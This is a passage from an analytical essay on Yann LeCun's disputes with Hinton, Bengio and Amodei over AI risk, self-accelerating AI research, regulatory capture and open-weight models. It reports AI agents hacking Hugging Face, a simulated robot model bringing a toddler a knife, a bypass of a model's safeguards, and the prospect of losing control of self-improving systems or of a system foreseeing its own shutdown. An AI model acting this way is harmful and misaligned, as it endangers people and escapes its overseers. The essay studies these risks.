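LeCun's account would lead us to expect the laundry result, since cloth is among the most unpredictable household objects. The 61 successes are harder to reconcile with his account, as is a ranking in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), where LLMs hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. Coding skill evidently carries over to some physical tasks. But a simulator is more orderly than a real kitchen, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

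Poor understanding of the physical world doesn't by itself make an AI safe. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they only had to answer in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers chose situations likely to expose failures, so the rate is not a reliable estimate for ordinary use. But the result supports LeCun's warning about agents that can't foresee what their actions will do.

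### Can AI speed up AI research?

The dispute matters most when the work being automated is AI research itself. On 28 September 2026, Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others warned that automating this work could cause an "intelligence explosion", compressing years of progress into months or less. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), they wrote that losing control of the resulting systems could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction.

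They cite Anthropic's figures, which show that AI did 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) tentatively extrapolates that AI could be doing months-long research projects by mid-2028. One company could then have the equivalent of millions of top researchers, because it can run as many copies of an AI system as its computers allow.

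Whether this would set off an explosion depends on the returns to research effort, called *r*. Roughly, *r* is the number of times AI's research ability doubles when the total research effort doubles. If *r* is 1.2, doubling the effort multiplies ability by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. Ability then grows by more than effort did, so progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down. The Chinese journalist 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, reports that the paper uses estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If those returns continued after full automation, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

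This is incompatible with LeCun's expectation of gradual progress in many separate fields. But Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors don't treat the explosion as certain. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, lists the obstacles they acknowledge: too little computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs.

The disagreement is over whether progress in domains where answers can be checked is enough to speed up AI research. Much of that research is coding, and a computer can score many of the experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book behind the If Anyone Builds It site, argued after the Riemann proof that the methods behind it should work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He thinks the exception LeCun makes for checkable domains covers the very work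 that could lead to dangerous AI.

LeCun told Manyika that human-level AI still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs. A computer can check whether a program runs more easily than whether a research direction is worth five years of work. METR's results give him some support. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise cautions that the recent speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

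Such gaps limit the speed-up but don't prevent it. If AI did 80% of AI research instantly and people did the other 20% at their present pace, research would go five times faster. LeCun's exception would keep progress close to its present speed only if the uncheckable part were most of the work.

Some acceleration has apparently begun. METR's staff examined Anthropic from the inside and concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). They thought that AI probably accounted for most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing (Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the findings). Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic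 in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The estimate concerns progress on LLMs, so if LeCun is right that they are a dead end, the acceleration may only bring companies to the limits of LLMs sooner.

### If language models are a dead end

An AI system does not need human-level ability in every field to be dangerous. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 used coding skills, and it is easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked. Hospitals, banks and power grids all run on software, so a system that far exceeded people at coding alone could do enormous damage, even if it could not do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

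Even if LeCun is right that LLMs will never get that far, the risk is only delayed, since he too expects machines to become smarter than people eventually. Dan Williams observes that the best sceptical arguments dispute the speed and scale of AI progress but not its direction, and this is true of LeCun's. The delay could be valuable if people used it to work out how to control such machines. But it could also be short, since LLMs that are good at coding and mathematics may help researchers find what LLMs lack.

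LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build AI with world models as an alternative to language models. He argues that a system has to be able to predict the results of its actions before anyone can trust it to act safely. A system with that ability could foresee that a plan would hurt someone, but also that someone was about to switch it off.

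## Do extinction warnings serve incumbents and harm open research?

LeCun's second claim is that extinction warnings would do political harm. In an October 2023 post on X, described in The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he argued that scientists such as Hinton and Bengio frighten people and that companies use the fear to lobby for regulation. He thought governments would then regulate open-source AI out of existence, leaving a few companies from America's West Coast and China in control of AI. LeCun expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, so those companies would largely decide what people learn. He wrote that this kept him up at night.

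He mainly wants to protect open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, run on computers that their owners control. The evidence for his chain of events is uneven:

| Step | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Warnings frighten lawmakers and the public | Good for lawmakers, mostly anecdotal for the public |
| Lawmakers pass rules that only large companies can meet | Weak: California's best-known bill spared small developers, and the governor vetoed it |
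| Governments restrict open-weight models | US officials have considered it, but the models they forced offline in 2026 were closed |
| A few companies control what people learn | A forecast, which competition from open-weight models makes less likely |

### The exchange on X

LeCun and Max Tegmark, Bengio's partner in the Munk Debate, argued about corporate lobbying days before a British summit on AI safety, in posts quoted by DailyAI. On 29 October 2023 Tegmark wrote that nobody could refute the arguments for existential risk with "snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun replied that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying", and that they were attempting regulatory capture. He said Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to those lobbying for a ban on open AI research.

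Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. Hinton's best-known reply was to Andrew Ng, a cofounder of Google Brain, who had said that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open source. Hinton wrote that his leaving Google to speak freely about the threat did not fit this "conspiracy theory".

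Hinton's point is a better answer to Ng than to LeCun, who wrote that Hinton and Bengio were helping the companies "inadvertently". Economists call this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", because preachers and illegal sellers of alcohol both wanted bars to close on Sundays. The bootleggers profited even though the preachers were sincere. LeCun therefore needs to support his charge with evidence about what the companies wanted and what they got.

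LeCun had made the same charge earlier that month in a Financial Times interview, calling it "incredibly arrogant" of companies to think that only they could develop AI safely (summarised in The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*). He also signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* and joined researchers and investors in an open letter to President Biden, who had just issued an executive order on AI. *Open Source AI* (McNamara, 2023) describes the letter's main concern as possible restrictions on open-source AI.

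On 1 November LeCun wrote that regulating products, such as driver assistance, was fine, but that governments should not regulate research and development, particularly by limiting computing power. This distinction is hard to apply to open-weight models, because a developer who releases the weights is both publishing research and giving everyone a finished product.

### What governments did

LeCun had some grounds for concern. The Open Source Initiative's *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process March 25 2024* (2024) cites an October 2023 report in The Atlantic that the US Commerce Department was considering a blockade on a broad category of general-purpose AI programs. But by July 2024 the White House saw no need to restrict open-source AI for the time being, according to O'Brien's *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI* (2024).

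California's bill SB 1047 was a clearer test that year. It would have made developers test their most powerful models for the ability to cause critical harm, but only if a model cost more than $100 million to train. According to a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Hinton called the bill "a very sensible approach" and Bengio wrote an article supporting it. LeCun opposed it, as did the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI. The Alliance said the bill would burden open-source developers and limit start-ups' access to advanced models.

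The companies LeCun accused did not behave as his theory predicts. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, as did Meta. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic helped soften it and then declined to support or oppose the final version. Shaping a bill can be a form of capture, but the amendments reduced the burden on every developer the bill covered.

The $100 million threshold would have exempted nearly all start-ups and university groups. That does not fully answer the AI Alliance's objection, because many start-ups build on a large company's open-weight model, and a company that fears liability may not release one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*, he worried about innovation, but he also objected that smaller models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered.

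The next clash came in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations with little human involvement. When Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation, LeCun told him that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", The Stack reported. LeCun argued that Anthropic was using questionable studies to scare people into accepting rules that would shut out open models (The Decoder, *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*). A month earlier, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had accused the company of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

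The report prompted two senators, one from each party, to write to the national cyber director about it on 2 December and urge him to keep coordinating with Congress (Hassan and Ernst, 2025). But the hackers had used a closed model, so the case gave lawmakers little reason to restrict open ones.

The strongest government action was against Anthropic itself. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw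 the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

LeCun condemned the order a few days later at VivaTech, a Paris trade fair, although it affected the company he criticises most. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no."

The order is mixed evidence for LeCun's theory. The EFF, a digital rights group that criticised the order, says that Anthropic had contributed to public anxieties about these models. Earlier that month, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found too dangerous. But Anthropic's models were offline for nearly three weeks, so if the company was trying to capture its regulator, it failed badly. CyberScoop reports that five Democratic senators later complained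 that such unpredictable policy gave buyers more reason to choose Chinese open-weight models. The order does support LeCun's fear of dependence, because one letter from Washington cut off users worldwide.

### Fear among the public

LeCun complained that talk of extinction terrifies the public. He also told Forlini in October 2026 that followers of effective altruism in AI labs suffered from "paranoia" that led to poor decisions. Many members of this philosophical movement work on AI risk. Forlini agrees that the public is scared, and cites a Financial Times report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm.

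The distress is real, but its cause is harder to establish. These people hear more warnings than most, and they also know the systems better. Members of the public had read about the agents that hacked Hugging Face as well as predictions of extinction. Warnings also don't always increase fear. At the Munk Debate, support for the motion fell slightly after the audience heard Bengio and Tegmark argue for it and LeCun and Mitchell argue against it.

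Even if the warnings cause fear, whether they do more harm than good depends partly on whether the danger is real. Frightening a town about a sound dam does the town a disservice, but if the dam is cracked, the fear may save lives. LeCun's complaint about fear therefore depends more on his first claim than his complaint about lobbying does.

### The printing press and Project Tapestry

LeCun defends open-source AI on cultural and democratic grounds. In a 2026 speech at UN Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he said that every AI system is biased, so people need a variety of assistants for the same reason they need a variety of newspapers. Most countries lack the money or talent to build a leading language model alone. After he left Meta, he and colleagues at the AI Alliance started Project Tapestry to help countries build one together.

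Each partner would keep its own data, such as a national archive, and use its own computers to train the shared model on it. It would then send the others only updated parameters, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Engineers call this federated learning. Anyone could adapt the finished model to a local language or set of values. Groups from several European countries, India, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere took part in the first workshop, in Paris in May 2026.

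LeCun thinks the history of the web supports this approach. In the late 1990s a company that wanted to run a website had to buy proprietary computers and software, but within a few years open-source software on ordinary machines had replaced them. He calls the same shift in AI "inevitable". If he is right, market forces alone will not leave a few companies in control of AI, so the outcome he fears would require government intervention.

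LeCun compared limiting access to AI for security reasons to limiting the printing press in the 15th century, and called it "medieval obscurantism". At VivaTech he added that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had resisted the press, which went on to spread literacy (reported in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*). The comparison is a fair reminder that authorities often exaggerate the danger of knowledge they do not control. It works less well for AI agents, which can break into a computer network rather than only describe how to do it, as a book might. LeCun himself says that in coding, a skill hackers need, language models do more than repeat knowledge.

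### The dispute with Amodei

LeCun said at VivaTech that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". In a post on 22 November 2026, quoted in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026), he personally accused Amodei of "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to get open models outlawed and keep control himself. He called effective altruism, which he said "basically owns Anthropic", a "messianic cult".

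LeCun was responding to a video of Amodei's July 2023 testimony to a Senate committee, according to 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026). The article partly supports LeCun on GPT-2. OpenAI, where Amodei then helped to lead research, held back the full model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Cornell researchers later scored the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version half the size that OpenAI had already released. The fears look exaggerated in hindsight. But OpenAI published the full model in November 2019, which fits an honest misjudgement better than a plan to outlaw open models.

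In a July 2026 statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He said that barring American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals or hostile states. He asked instead for limits on chip sales to China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's), and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

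LeCun's word "illegal" therefore goes beyond what Anthropic has publicly asked for. But applying the same tests to all models could restrict open-weight models more than closed ones. Suppose testers find that a model gives useful help with biological weapons. The owner of a closed model can add filters and watch for suspicious users. The developer of an open-weight model can also add safeguards, but users can remove them. Unless researchers find safeguards that users can't remove, a strict test could keep the most capable open-weight models off the market, however much money their developers have.

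### Who gains?

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed-model companies would benefit from greater scrutiny of open-weight rivals. Anthropic has a particular grievance because the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its open-weight model Kimi K3. The Next Web reports that a critic finds Anthropic's position extremely convenient for the company, but adds that this does not make the safety case wrong.

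The wider industry does not fit the theory well. The heads of Meta, Nvidia and Amazon have dismissed fears of an AI takeover, which would be odd if those fears helped big technology companies in general. In July 2026 more than 200 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models (Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*). OpenAI and Google signed too, leaving Anthropic as the only leading lab that did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). So two of the three companies whose leaders LeCun accused in 2023 have publicly opposed the outcome he said they wanted. However, signing a letter commits a company to little, and only days earlier OpenAI had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

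LeCun has interests as well. Meta paid him while it was giving away its Llama models, perhaps hoping to make them the standard platform for AI, as Google did with Android for phones. In 2014, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited LeCun and other researchers to back him up when he asked Elon Musk to tone down warnings about AI. But LeCun also influenced Meta's policy. By his own account, he argued hard for releasing Llama 2 before Zuckerberg agreed, and he has kept the same view since leaving the company. His own company, AMI Labs, is committed to open source and sells an alternative to language models, so it would benefit if governments left open research alone and investors believed language models were a dead end.

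Neither Hinton nor Bengio sells a frontier model. Bengio might attract more funding for his safety research if people took the danger seriously, but that is a much smaller interest than a stake in a leading AI company.

Motives affect how much trust a speaker deserves, but they can't make a warning false. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds of danger after a warning = odds before × P(warning if danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

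Suppose a listener puts the chance of danger at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If self-interest would lead Amodei to give the same warning whether or not the danger were real, his warning is not evidence either way, and the listener's estimate should stay at 10% rather than fall towards zero. If Hinton were twice as likely to leave Google and speak out if the danger were real than if it were not, his doing so would raise the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. The same reasoning applies to LeCun's reassurance. A listener who can check an argument, such as Russell's coffee robot, does not need to trust the person who made it.

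### Weights that nobody can recall

The main reply to LeCun on openness is that a company that releases a model's weights can no longer monitor the model's use, cut off a criminal or repair a faulty safeguard. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that a company can do all three when it runs the model itself. Hinton put the objection more bluntly on X: "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer."

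LeCun thinks people greatly overstate the danger of misuse. At VivaTech he pointed out that email had brought spam and scams, and that people had dealt with them. The July letter also argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because outsiders can breach or misuse them and may be unable to see when the models fail. Hackers did misuse Claude, a closed model, in 2025, but Anthropic caught them because they were using its service, which gave it a record of their activity. Nobody would have had that record if the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

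Developments in 2026 made the danger harder to dismiss. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* concluded that language models "dramatically lower the bar" for successful cyberattacks. In June the US government judged Fable too dangerous for foreigners to use with faulty safeguards. By late July anyone could download Kimi K3, which approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). General performance is only a rough guide to hacking ability, but Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, skills like those of the agents that hacked Hugging Face may soon be available without company safeguards.

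Defenders can download the same models as criminals and use them to find and repair flaws before they are exploited. This makes openness easier to justify for cybersecurity than for biology. A software company can send out a repair in days, but Amodei warns that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Spam is a poor guide to that risk because no single message did enough damage to stop people from learning to filter the next one.

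One reason to test the most capable models before release is that a developer cannot take back a dangerous model, whereas a regulator who wrongly delays a safe one can approve it later. LeCun's best answer is that control over what people read and learn can also be hard to reverse, especially if a temporary restriction becomes permanent. A testing law could reduce that danger by setting deadlines, requiring published standards and letting developers appeal to a court. Anthropic had none of these protections when it received the Commerce Department's letter.
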